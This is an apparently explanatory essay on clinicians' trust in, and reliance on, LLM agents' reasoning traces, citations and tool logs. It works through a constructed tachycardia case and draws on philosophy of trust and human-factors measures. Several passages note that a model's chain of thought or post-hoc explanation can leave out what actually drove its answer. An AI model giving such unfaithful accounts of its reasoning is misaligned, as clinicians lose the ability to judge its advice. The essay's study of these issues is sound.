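# When clinicians can trust the reasoning of an AI agent: transparency, cited sources and reliance in medical decisions

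## What a reasoning trace is and what a clinician is asked to trust

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient while she is deciding what to do. Older forms include alerts about drug interactions and calculators that turn a few measurements into a risk score. Newer forms use large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. They can answer clinical questions asked in ordinary language. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists early-stage decision support among the current medical uses of LLMs, along with summaries of patient records, clinical documentation and conversations with patients.

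Along with an answer, many of these systems show written steps, the searches and calculations they ran, and the sources they cite. Together these make up a reasoning trace. Traces are appealing because a clinician who knows how a recommendation came about seems better able to judge it than one who sees only the recommendation. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, hope that clinicians will be able to inspect outside evidence instead of having to accept an opaque model's output without checking it. But a trace can contain several different kinds of text, which do not all give the same grounds for trust.

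### One recommendation and its trace

The following case is constructed, on the model of an example in Yan and colleagues. A 26-year-old man comes to an emergency department with palpitations that began an hour ago. His pulse is 190 and regular, his blood pressure is holding, and he has asthma that his inhalers control poorly. The physician reads the electrocardiogram (ECG) as supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the heart's main pumping chambers. She has adenosine in mind, the usual first drug. Before ordering it she asks the hospital's AI system, which recommends verapamil, given slowly into a vein. Under the recommendation she finds five steps:

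1. The ECG shows a regular, narrow-complex tachycardia, consistent with a supraventricular origin.
2. The standard first drug is adenosine.
3. The patient has poorly controlled asthma, and adenosine can cause bronchospasm, a sudden tightening of the airways.
4. A guideline search on adenosine and asthma returned two documents.
5. Verapamil is an accepted alternative in a stable patient.

Two citations follow, one to a cardiology guideline and one to a review article on adenosine and the airways. The physician has a minute or two.

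An LLM by itself would have answered from what it learned in training. The hospital's system is an LLM agent, which takes several steps on its own before it answers, such as searching guidelines or running a calculator. Yan and colleagues define agentic AI partly by whether the user can see the tool calls and their outputs. Earlier reasoning models, they say, only produce a rationale that nothing outside the model supports. An agent's tools can include access to patient records. OpenAI's *ChatGPT connects health records and healthcare sources* describes a product in which clinicians can review authorized patient information, and a plugin that draws on nine official healthcare sources.

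The guideline search in step 4 is an example of retrieval. Software finds documents that match a query and adds passages from them to the model's input, which the model then uses to write its answer. This can fail if the search misses the relevant document or the model misreports a document the search found.

The same advice would be wrong if a heart ultrasound from last spring, filed in the patient's record, had found a severely weakened left ventricle. Verapamil reduces the force of the heartbeat further and can cause collapse in such a patient. If the agent never opened the ultrasound report, it would still produce the same five steps and the same two citations, word for word.

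### What passes for "the reasoning"

The raw chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, is the text closest to the model's own working. The developer's blog post *What is reasoning* (2026) explains that the model writes into a scratchpad in the same kind of text as its answer, and software then routes the scratchpad into a separate stream. Models learn to write this way in training. According to Ren and colleagues, some developers give a model worked examples that spell out the intermediate steps, and some reward it, either for a correct final answer alone or for accuracy, safety and coherent reasoning together. Neither kind of reward is given for reporting what produced the answer, and researchers have documented chains of thought that omit factors that influenced it.

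Even so, the raw text could be valuable to the physician. The model might have written that it had no information on the patient's ventricle and would assume a normal one. In the second version of the case, that would be the most useful sentence for her to read, but she would have to find it first. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that its reasoning models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. The longest traces would take too long to read while treating a patient with a pulse of 190.

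Vendors often display a summary in place of the raw text. The summary is short enough to read, and the physician can check each medical statement in it just as she could in the original. However, she cannot tell why something is missing. If the summary does not mention the ventricle, the model may never have considered it, or the summary may have left it out.

She could also ask the system why it did not choose adenosine, and it would write a paragraph about asthma. The model writes this explanation after it has made the recommendation, so the paragraph will tend to fit the recommendation whatever led to it. The explanation may still be medically sound, and she can compare it with what she knows. She learns the case for verapamil, which is useful, but she has no guarantee that the same considerations led the model to recommend it.

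The software around the model can record a log of tool calls without relying on the model's own account. The log can list the search terms, the documents returned, the numbers entered into a calculator and the parts of the record that the agent opened. The physician can repeat the search or correct a wrong number. In the second version of the case, the log would list the ECG, the medication list and the admission note, but no heart ultrasound. She could spot the oversight if she thought to look for something missing. She cannot see from the log how the model used the documents it retrieved, and a guideline may have come back from the search without influencing the answer. A log is independent of the model's account only when the software writes it, so a model-generated sentence claiming a search of the guidelines does not count as a log.

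Finally, citations point to sources outside the system. The physician can open the guideline and read what its committee wrote about asthma without relying on the model's honesty or competence. This takes time that she may not have. It also answers only the general part of the question, because a guideline can establish that verapamil is unsafe with a badly weakened ventricle, but not that this patient has one.

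### What current products display

Of these five things, clinicians are now least likely to see the raw chain of thought. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary. The current developer guides (Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models and Google's *Gemini thinking*) describe what another company's software receives from a model through the vendor's programming interface, the API. A hospital product built on one of these models can show its users no more of the reasoning than the API returns.

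| Vendor and models | Reasoning text by default | Reasoning text on request | Raw chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | None | A summary, which a different model writes | Encrypted only |
| OpenAI, hosted reasoning models | None | A summary, on models that support it | Not readable |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | None | A summary, sometimes empty | Encrypted only |

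Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the thinking, and Google describes its own as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts. A clinician cannot check either statement because she never sees the full text. She could also mistake a summary for the thinking itself, since the two can be written in the same style. In OpenAI's example for developers, a summary about the capital of France is in the first person and reads like someone thinking aloud. Google also warns developers that reasoning in the form of images may come without any text summary. In the case of the fast heartbeat, the clinician could therefore see least about how the model read the ECG, on which everything after step 1 depends.

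Some models do give out the raw text. OpenAI publishes the gpt-oss models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to developers how to process their chain of thought. But OpenAI advises against showing it to end users, and its hosted models do not offer it. Developers also cannot count on getting around this restriction by asking a model to write out its thinking in the answer. Anthropic notes that several of its current models may refuse such a request. A hospital product that instructs its model to "explain the reasoning" will therefore display, at best, an explanation written for the reader.

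Tool calls are easier to obtain. When a Claude model calls a tool that the developer has supplied, it stops and waits for the developer's software to send back the result, so that software has both the call and the result and could show them to the physician. Showing them is a design choice, and products from the same vendor can differ. Yan and colleagues had to collect their traces from the ChatGPT website in June 2025 because they could not see the details of the tool calls through the API.

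Products for clinicians advertise citations. The overview in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, a version of ChatGPT for verified clinicians in the United States, lists clinical search, citations and a deep research function among its features, but not a display of reasoning steps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, which describes the version for organizations, also promises clinical answers with citations from peer-reviewed studies and guidelines. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, a company spokesperson says that the product uses only medical sources for its healthcare citations. That claim concerns the quality of the sources and doesn't address whether a given source establishes the sentence it is cited for.

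### Trust, reliance and the quality of a trace

Trust is an attitude, the belief that one can depend on an adviser, and researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings. Reliance is what a person does with the advice. The physician may rate the system highly after reading its five steps but still give adenosine out of habit, or she may think little of it but order verapamil because the department is full. Yan and colleagues make a similar distinction but call both parts trust, using "cognitive" for the judgement of the reasoning and "behavioral" for the willingness to adopt the decision. Behavioral trust in this sense is still not reliance, because a physician can be willing to adopt a recommendation without having ordered the drug.

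Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. In the case, that means giving verapamil to the patient with the healthy ventricle and withholding it from the patient with the weak one. Ordering it for the second patient would be over-reliance, and rejecting the sound advice to give it to the first patient, and giving adenosine instead, would be under-reliance. A physician who always follows the system and one who never does would each get one of the two patients right, so researchers score the two kinds of error separately. Ideally, a clinician's trust is calibrated, meaning that it depends on how reliable the system is on the case at hand rather than on a good general impression of it.

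Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose the physician notices the word "cardiomyopathy" (disease of the heart muscle) in an old note, feels a moment's doubt, and orders verapamil anyway because the system has searched the guidelines and she has not. Her error is over-reliance, caused by automation bias. Over-reliance can also occur without automation bias. If the ultrasound were in another hospital's files and the patient didn't know about it, she might check everything available to her and still follow wrong advice.

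Three further terms describe the trace itself. A trace is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer. Step 3 gives the asthma as the reason for avoiding adenosine. If the model still recommended verapamil after someone deleted the asthma from the record, there would be reason to doubt that the asthma had influenced the answer. A trace is sound if its steps are medically correct and support the conclusion. A sound trace may still be unfaithful, since the model might have settled on verapamil because of an accident in the question's wording and then supplied correct pharmacology. A faithful report of a mistaken belief is unsound, but it can still help the physician because she can see the mistake and catch it. In the second version of the case, each step is true, but the conclusion does not follow without a premise about the ventricle. To notice the gap, she has to supply that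 premise herself.

Citation support means that a source establishes the claim it is attached to, rather than only sharing its topic. Suppose the review article turns out to be about volunteers who inhaled adenosine in a laboratory. It is a real article about adenosine and asthma, so it looks right at a glance, but it does not establish what happens when a physician injects the drug to stop a tachycardia. Smaller gaps also count, such as when a source advises caution but the claim uses the word "never".

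A physician at the bedside wants to know whether verapamil is right for this man. The trace helps her if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong, and if she can spot the difference in the time she has. The five steps and two citations don't help her, because they are identical for both patients. Reading them may well make her more confident, but she still won't know which of the two patients she is treating. A log that showed which records the agent had opened would do better. A trace should therefore be judged by whether it helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong, which ratings of trust do not measure. Vendors leave this judgment to the user. OpenAI reminds clinicians that they remain responsible for all care decisions and should verify information independently "as appropriate", but gives no rule for when that is.

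## Philosophical arguments: relying on an adviser one cannot fully check

Doctors act every day on advice they have not checked. A physician starts an antibiotic because of a laboratory report without repeating the culture, or changes a dose because a specialist recommends it. Philosophers have studied this kind of dependence for decades, mostly between people. Their arguments are relevant to when the physician in the adenosine case may act on a recommendation whose origins she can only partly see.

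### Trust and mere reliance

People can rely on someone without trusting him. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier imagines customers who keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. They may count on new security guards to frighten poisoners off, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. If they also count on him to want his customers unharmed, they trust him. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, so someone who trusts can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbors could use his regular habits as a clock, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in one day, though he might have disappointed them.

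Baier adds that people who trust someone usually leave something they value in that person's care, with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped that discretion, even if she acts out of good will. An LLM agent also has some discretion, since it chooses which parts of the patient's record to open. It is much harder to say what good will toward the patient would be in such a system.

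Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, concludes that doctors and patients can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, quote a passage in which he explains that the systems can be reliable but not trustworthy because they lack the right kind of motivation. Greater accuracy would not change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes that trust can be out of place simply because the conditions for it do not exist, and Hatherley makes a claim of that type. He worries that patients who have to rely on such systems will have less trust in their relationships with clinicians.

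The replies mostly start from a different account of trust. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that medical AI can be trustworthy on at least one philosophical account of trust between agents. One could also define trust as reliance with little monitoring, which doesn't require the system to have human qualities. According to *Misplaced trust and distrust* (2024), skeptics regard talk of trusting machines as a category error and fear that it will serve as ethics washing, a show of ethics with little substance. Human-factors researchers who use Lee and See's model of trust apply the word to machines without settling this dispute.

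Good will can matter in practice between colleagues, even though neither side's definition tells the physician whether verapamil is right. A cardiologist who cares what happens to the patient has a reason to volunteer that he has not seen the ultrasound. The physician cannot assume that an LLM agent will do the same, so she needs another way to find out what it left unchecked. She may also place her trust in people. De Proost and Pozzi consider the institutions around medical AI and what might repair them when they are untrustworthy. A hospital that tests a system and withdraws it when it fails has motives she can assess.

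In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a form of trust that people can have toward objects, in which they stop questioning whether something can do its job. A climber stops thinking about whether her rope is reliable, and someone who trusts an online calendar simply goes to the events it lists. Doctors use much hospital software in roughly this way, with good reason, because a doctor who questioned every device would have no attention left for the patient. But a climber can inspect her rope beforehand and expect it to behave much the same all day, whereas an LLM agent may be right about one patient and wrong about the next. A physician therefore cannot decide once that the agent is reliable and stop questioning it. A reasoning trace gives her something to question, but it may also lead her to stop questioning too early, because a tidy series of steps can look as if someone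 has already checked it.

### Depending on other people's evidence

Dependence can still be rational. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think someone else has it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, recounts Hardwig's observation that he believes many things without having the evidence himself. Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but the world is too large, and his time and intellect too limited, to do so for all. Similarly, the physician has probably not read the trials behind adenosine, and if she insisted on doing so for every drug, she would treat very few patients.

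An LLM complicates Hardwig's argument, which requires that someone ultimately has the evidence. When the agent reports a guideline correctly, the physician depends on the committee that read the trials, and the agent only relays the committee's conclusion. But the agent can also produce a plausible claim that no one has ever established, in which case there may be no expert for her to depend on. The two kinds of claim can look alike, so she needs reason to believe both that some expert has the evidence and that the agent reported the expert's conclusion accurately. A citation is useful here mainly because it lets her consult the expert source directly.

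O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC lectures on trust, is a common starting point for asking how a clinician can tell whether to trust an adviser. O'Neill argues that people should trust trustworthy advisers and refuse to trust the rest. More trust is not a sensible aim in itself, since people can trust the wrong adviser. To trust well, they need information they can judge, which new technology does not automatically supply. Collins (2009), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Fourth and Fifth Estates*, draws on the same lectures for the point that information technologies spread reliable information very well but disrupt the ways people ordinarily judge one another's claims.

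In complicated matters, most people have to rely on proxy evidence, such as a summary from an auditor or examiner who has judged the thing itself and can explain it to less expert people. Such evidence fails if it is too complex, irrelevant or otherwise unusable. By this standard, a vendor that released tens of thousands of words of raw reasoning would disclose a great deal but help the physician very little. A single line stating that the agent had not opened a heart ultrasound would be more useful, because she could act on it within a minute. The vendors' summaries are short enough, but because the vendors hide the full text, the summaries resemble a company's audit of itself.

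### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman meant all five for human advisers, and some apply better than others to an LLM agent.

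A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true. But she can notice when one expert answers every objection while the other keeps repeating himself, and she may reasonably take this as a sign of who knows more. This sign is weaker with an LLM, which can reply fluently to almost any objection, even a correct one. If a physician asks whether verapamil is safe for a patient with a weak heart and receives a confident paragraph, she learns little from its confidence, but she can use a specific statement in it that she can check.

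A second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if he would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman expresses this as a likelihood ratio. Given that the first expert has made the claim, the ratio is the probability that the second agrees if the claim is true, divided by the probability that he agrees if it is false. A disciple who repeats whatever his teacher says has a ratio of 1, so his agreement adds no evidence.

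For illustration, suppose the physician puts the chance that the recommendation is right at 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1. A pharmacist who reads the record for himself agrees with 90 percent of right recommendations and 30 percent of wrong ones, so his agreement triples the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. A second copy of the same model agrees with 95 percent of recommendations whether they are right or wrong, so its agreement leaves the chance at 75 percent. Agreement from another company's model is worth something in between, because the two models may have learned from much the same text and may retrieve the same guideline. Similarly, two citations can provide no more evidence than one if both rely on the same trial.

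**Credentials and appraisals.** A medical license is informative partly because people who have one medical skill usually have related ones. Someone who has passed cardiology examinations can almost certainly read an ultrasound report and would think to ask for one. An examination score is weaker evidence about an LLM agent, which might correctly answer a question about weakened ventricles but fail to open a patient's ultrasound report. Approval by a hospital committee is better evidence if the committee tested the system on the task in question, but it may stop being valid without notice when a vendor replaces the underlying model.

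**Interests and biases.** The agent earns no fee from prescribing verapamil, but the company behind it has an interest in frequent use and satisfied users. Training can also leave a model with tendencies that resemble a bias, such as favoring the kind of answer that was rewarded. A clinician can ask a colleague about his ties to a drug company, but with a model she mostly has to rely on outsiders who have tested it for such tendencies, because they may not appear in its reasoning trace.

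Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. A person who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse occurs on the day an astronomer predicted. Medical outcomes are rarely so easy to interpret. If a man with palpitations recovers after taking verapamil, he might have recovered on another drug too, and a single physician will see few patients like him in a year. Her impression of the AI system is therefore a poor substitute for an audit that counts right and wrong recommendations over many patients. Her impression is also likely to be too favorable if she never learns of the harm from advice she followed.

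*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 paper, distinguishes two ways to decide whom to believe, assessing the issue oneself or assessing the reliability of the people who testify. It considers the first extremely unpromising for a novice, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. This applies less to a physician, who has training too. She can read the ECG and see whether step 1 of the trace is right, and she already knows that adenosine is the usual drug.

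This advantage shrinks when she leaves her own field. The same emergency physician would be close to a novice in judging a recommendation about chemotherapy for a rare tumor. The steps she can check most easily also tend to be the ones she needed no help with. Finally, she can judge only the argument in front of her, and in the case of the weakened ventricle, every sentence of that argument would pass her check.

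### Whether reliability is enough

If track record is the best evidence, perhaps a clinician needs nothing else. Much of the philosophical debate on this is about whether doctors may use a system that returns a label or a number, such as a program that sorts pictures of skin lesions, when nobody can say how it reached the result.

Medicine's history supports those who would let clinicians rely on advice they cannot fully check. Clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding the mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Trials and experience showed that these drugs worked. Plausible explanations, however, have seriously misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make recurrence less likely, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that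 they were wrong. A doctor who demands a plausible explanation before she accepts a well-tested result may therefore do harm. Such explanations should be even more worrying when they come from LLMs, which can produce one for nearly anything. On this view, hospitals should restrict each system to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as a drug's approval covers particular conditions.

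Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the position a theoretical basis, starting with an argument against transparency as a remedy. Suppose an algorithm classifies skin cancers, and a second program shows how the first one works, perhaps with a heat map over the picture. To believe that the display represents the first algorithm correctly, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, whose workings she cannot check either. Some current products fit this description closely, since a different model writes the summary of the reasoning that the user sees.

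Their alternative is computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a system's result if a reliable process produced it, that is, one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. She can know that the process is reliable without seeing inside it. Four indicators support this:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data
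- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result comes from the core of the model or from some accident of how its makers built it
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge, meaning the judgment of specialists who evaluate and approve the system

In their example, an AI system calculates chemotherapy doses, and medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because the system has proved reliable.

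Durán and Jongsma define reliability by comparison. The next results of a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that has so far been right by luck. That is surely true, but it does not establish how reliable a system must be for a hospital to use it. Their position on transparency shifts. They deny that more transparency is always necessary, then call it necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability, and propose it as a further indicator. If a trace were treated as one indicator among several, it would at least have a modest role that the evidence could confirm or refute.

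Critics object that doctors cannot resolve disagreements with an opaque system, that they cannot take responsibility for its advice, and that patients are owed reasons. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 review, collects arguments for the first two objections. When two equally experienced physicians disagree, they explain their reasoning to each other and may discover a mistake or a blind spot. When a physician disagrees with an algorithm, it is unclear how much weight the algorithm's suggestion deserves. Philosophers don't agree on how she should respond even when a human peer disagrees with her. On the "equal weight" view, she should become less confident, while on the "steadfast" view, she may keep to her own judgment. Comparing confidence does not help much, because 80 percent may mean very different things from a model and from a doctor, and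 complex models are often overconfident.

Some writers in the review go further and hold that an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning to a physician or a patient. This was more plausible for programs that return only a label than it is for an LLM agent, which gives reasons the physician can dispute. She can find an error in one of its steps, as she would in a colleague's argument. But if she refutes a reason that played no part in the recommendation, she has learned little about whether the recommendation is right. For the exchange to work like one between colleagues, the agent's reasoning trace must be open to criticism and also faithful to how the agent reached its recommendation.

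The critics argue that a doctor cannot answer for advice she does not understand. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, whose workings they may not fully understand. The comparison holds only up to a point, because a scanner gives the doctor a picture to interpret, whereas an agent does some of the interpreting for her and gives her a conclusion about treatment. She can fairly answer for the decision to use a tested system for a suitable task, but whether she can also answer for a particular recommendation depends on what she could have checked. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a 2026 paper, uses the term "reliability gap" for cases where neither clinician nor patient can verify the algorithm's work, and relies on clinicians' competence and commitment to patients to close it. That asks a lot of clinicians, since the same paper describes some who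 accept results without proper analysis when time is short. Some legal rules instead require that clinicians be able to review the basis of the advice.

The reasons owed to patients are different, because they mostly concern the treatments rather than the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma discuss the worry that a system might rank treatments by how long they extend life when a patient cares more about avoiding suffering. They answer that the harm comes from offering only one option, not from opacity, and that the doctor must be able to explain the treatments rather than the program. This seems right for the man with palpitations, who needs to know what adenosine might do to his airways and what verapamil might do to his blood pressure. A medically sound explanation from the agent could help the physician prepare for that conversation even if it did not describe how the agent reached its answer,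 provided she has checked it and can give the reasons as her own. If she could tell him only that the system is usually right, he would have no reason to prefer one drug to the other.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge that putting interpretability before accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate black boxes, which is itself a reason for designers to take interpretability seriously. This is a sensible point about adoption, since an accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it. But the preference is not evidence that interpretable systems lead to better decisions, because doctors could simply find the explanations reassuring. The 2025 review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against black boxes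 that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

### A good record and an unusual patient

The two positions differ most clearly when a system with a good average record is used for an atypical patient. In an example with invented numbers, the hospital has audited the agent's advice for 1,000 patients with the same kind of fast heart rhythm.

| Patients in the audit | Number | Right advice | Share right |
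|---|---|---|---|
| Without a severely weakened ventricle | 970 | 960 | 99.0% |
| With a severely weakened ventricle | 30 | 6 | 20.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 966 | 96.6% |

A physician who knows nothing about the patient's ventricle is justified in thinking that the recommendation is very probably right. If he is one of the thirty, she is justified but mistaken. Defenders of reliability can accept this, since even an excellent laboratory test is sometimes wrong. But once she knows that his ventricle is weak, the 96.6 percent figure no longer applies to him, and she should use the 20 percent figure if the hospital has calculated it. A system's reliability is always relative to some group of patients, and the argument from reliability does not by itself determine which group she should use.

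Durán and Jongsma recognize part of the problem. They note that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Reliability can also vary between patients in one hospital. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, discuss algorithms that perform better for some social groups than for others, a difference that a single average would conceal. Auditing smaller groups could reveal such differences, but the groups soon become too small, especially for unusual patients. The hospital has thirty patients with weak ventricles, perhaps two who also have asthma, and possibly none who has both conditions and is 26 years old.

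Demanding an explanation works no better if any explanation will do. The five steps are the same for either patient, so their likelihood ratio is 1, and reading them leaves the chance that the advice is right at 96.6 percent. The physician could ask for more detail about asthma and adenosine and receive several correct paragraphs without learning any more about the ultrasound.

A log of the records that the agent opened could be more useful. Suppose the agent had opened a heart ultrasound report in 773 of the 966 cases where its advice was right, but in only 4 of the 34 where it was wrong. The report would then appear in the log nearly seven times as often when the advice was right as when it was wrong. When the report is missing from the log, 30 of 223 recommendations are wrong, or about 13 percent, compared with 3.4 percent overall. The advice is still probably right, so the physician has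 no reason to reject it outright, but she does have a reason to look for the ultrasound report. She can use the log to judge how reliable the agent is likely to be for this patient, even without learning why it made the recommendation.

The log is also useful in a disagreement. Suppose the man's cardiologist has already told her about the weak ventricle, and the agent recommends verapamil anyway. From the recommendation alone, she cannot tell whether the agent considered the ventricle and judged the drug safe, or never learned of it. If it did consider the ventricle, its good record might lead her to reconsider. If the log shows that it never opened the report, she and the agent were not judging the same evidence, and she can keep to her view without deciding whose judgment is generally better. The critics are right on this point, because she could not have learned from an overall accuracy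 figure whether the agent had opened the report.

For some patients, none of this is enough. The ultrasound may be in another hospital's files or may never have been done, so a missing log entry means only that the agent had nothing to open. The agent may also have opened the right ECG and misread it, so the clinician has to read the tracing herself. Durán and Jongsma insist that even a well-justified belief that the advice is right does not settle what to do. In their example, an algorithm predicts a dangerous infection in a preterm baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once and others would wait for symptoms, and both would say they were putting safety first. For the man with palpitations, a wrong dose of verapamil could cause collapse, while a bedside ultrasound of his heart takes a few minutes. As long as he is stable, a 3.4 percent chance of error may be reason enough to do the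 ultrasound.

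## Human-factors theory: what appropriate reliance is and how to measure it

Pilots and ship's officers had to decide when to rely on machines long before clinicians consulted language models. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, have examined mistakes in these decisions for decades. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the main ones, and later researchers kept their terms. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is failing to use automation that could have helped.

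False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, and a drug alert flags every dangerous one but also 5 percent of the safe ones. About 50 of every 51 alerts will then be false, and a clinician who gets used to dismissing them may dismiss the real one too. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result. A hospital comes close to this if it expects clinicians to catch an AI agent's mistakes but gives them no time to look for any.

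### What trust in automation rests on

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, attribute misuse and disuse partly to trust that does not match what the automation can do. After the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

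Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also matter. The link between trust and reliance can be fairly weak. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they relied on an AI system accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to give higher ratings, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to give lower ones. These correlations do not establish cause, but they suggest that a designer who aims for high ratings could end up favoring explanations over evidence.

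Lee and See sort the information that people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

A reasoning trace mostly describes the agent's process. It is a poor guide to performance, because the physician cannot learn from one trace how often the agent has been right. The vendor's documentation is a better guide to purpose, although a log could reveal an unsuitable use, such as a search of adult guidelines for a child. Lee and See point out that people also infer one of these three from another, for example by expecting good performance from a process they understand. This inference can be mistaken with an LLM. If the five steps do not describe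 how the model arrived at verapamil, understanding them is no reason to expect the model to perform well.

Calibration, in Lee and See's sense, is the overall match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Resolution is how finely that trust distinguishes between higher and lower capability. In the invented hospital audit, a physician who assumes that every recommendation has a 96.6 percent chance of being right, the agent's overall accuracy, is well calibrated on average. But her resolution is very poor, because she trusts the agent just as much for patients with severely weakened ventricles, for whom it was usually wrong.

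Trust can also be more or less specific. It has high functional specificity when a person trusts some parts of a system more than others, and high temporal specificity when her trust changes as the situation affects what the system can do. A trace can improve functional specificity if it separates the ECG reading from the guideline search, since the physician can then accept the search and still read the ECG herself. It can improve resolution or temporal specificity only if it tends to look different when the agent is less reliable.

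### Two ratios for two kinds of error

The obvious way to measure appropriate reliance is to count how often clinicians follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. But if the physician already meant to give verapamil and the AI then recommends it, her order does not reveal whether she relied on the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide, show them the advice, and let them decide again. They set aside the cases in which the person's first answer agreed with the AI's, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

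RAIR = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases where the person kept her right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a person who always made the right choice about switching to the AI's answer would score 1 on both. In this invented example, a physician decides 100 cases, once with only the AI's answer and once with the answer and a reasoning trace. For simplicity, she never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

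| Physician's first decision and AI's advice | Cases | Finally right, answer only | Finally right, answer and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Physician wrong, AI right | 20 | 8 | 15 |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 76 | 80 |

With the trace, her accuracy rises from 76 to 80 percent. Her RAIR rises from 40 percent (8/20) to 75 percent (15/20), while her RSR falls from 80 percent (8/10) to 50 percent (5/10). The trace would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But the AI alone is also right in 80 cases, so she would have done equally well by accepting all its recommendations. Her reliance is therefore not appropriate by the standard of Schemmer and colleagues, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either does alone.

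Whether the trace is an improvement also depends on how much each kind of error harms patients. With only the answer, she rejects right advice 12 times and follows wrong advice twice. With the trace, she makes each error five times. If following wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the total harm rises from 18 units to 20, even though her errors fall from 14 to 10.

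The results in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) resemble this trade-off. RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed out important features, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. The effect sizes are very uncertain, with the estimated fall in RSR ranging from 1.0 to 24.6 percent.

Schemmer and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and gave about half of them explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict. RAIR was 38.9 percent with the highlights and 29.6 percent without. RSR was 69.5 percent with them and 71.9 percent without, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI more often. That may be too strong, because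 their reported statistics are compatible with a fall in RSR of about ten percentage points, as large as the rise in RAIR.

The two ratios also leave out the ten cases in which the physician and the AI were both wrong. These could be some of the most dangerous cases, because nothing prompts her to look again. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people looked less critically at an AI's reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion. A good trace might help in these cases by making her doubt their shared answer, but neither ratio would measure that benefit.

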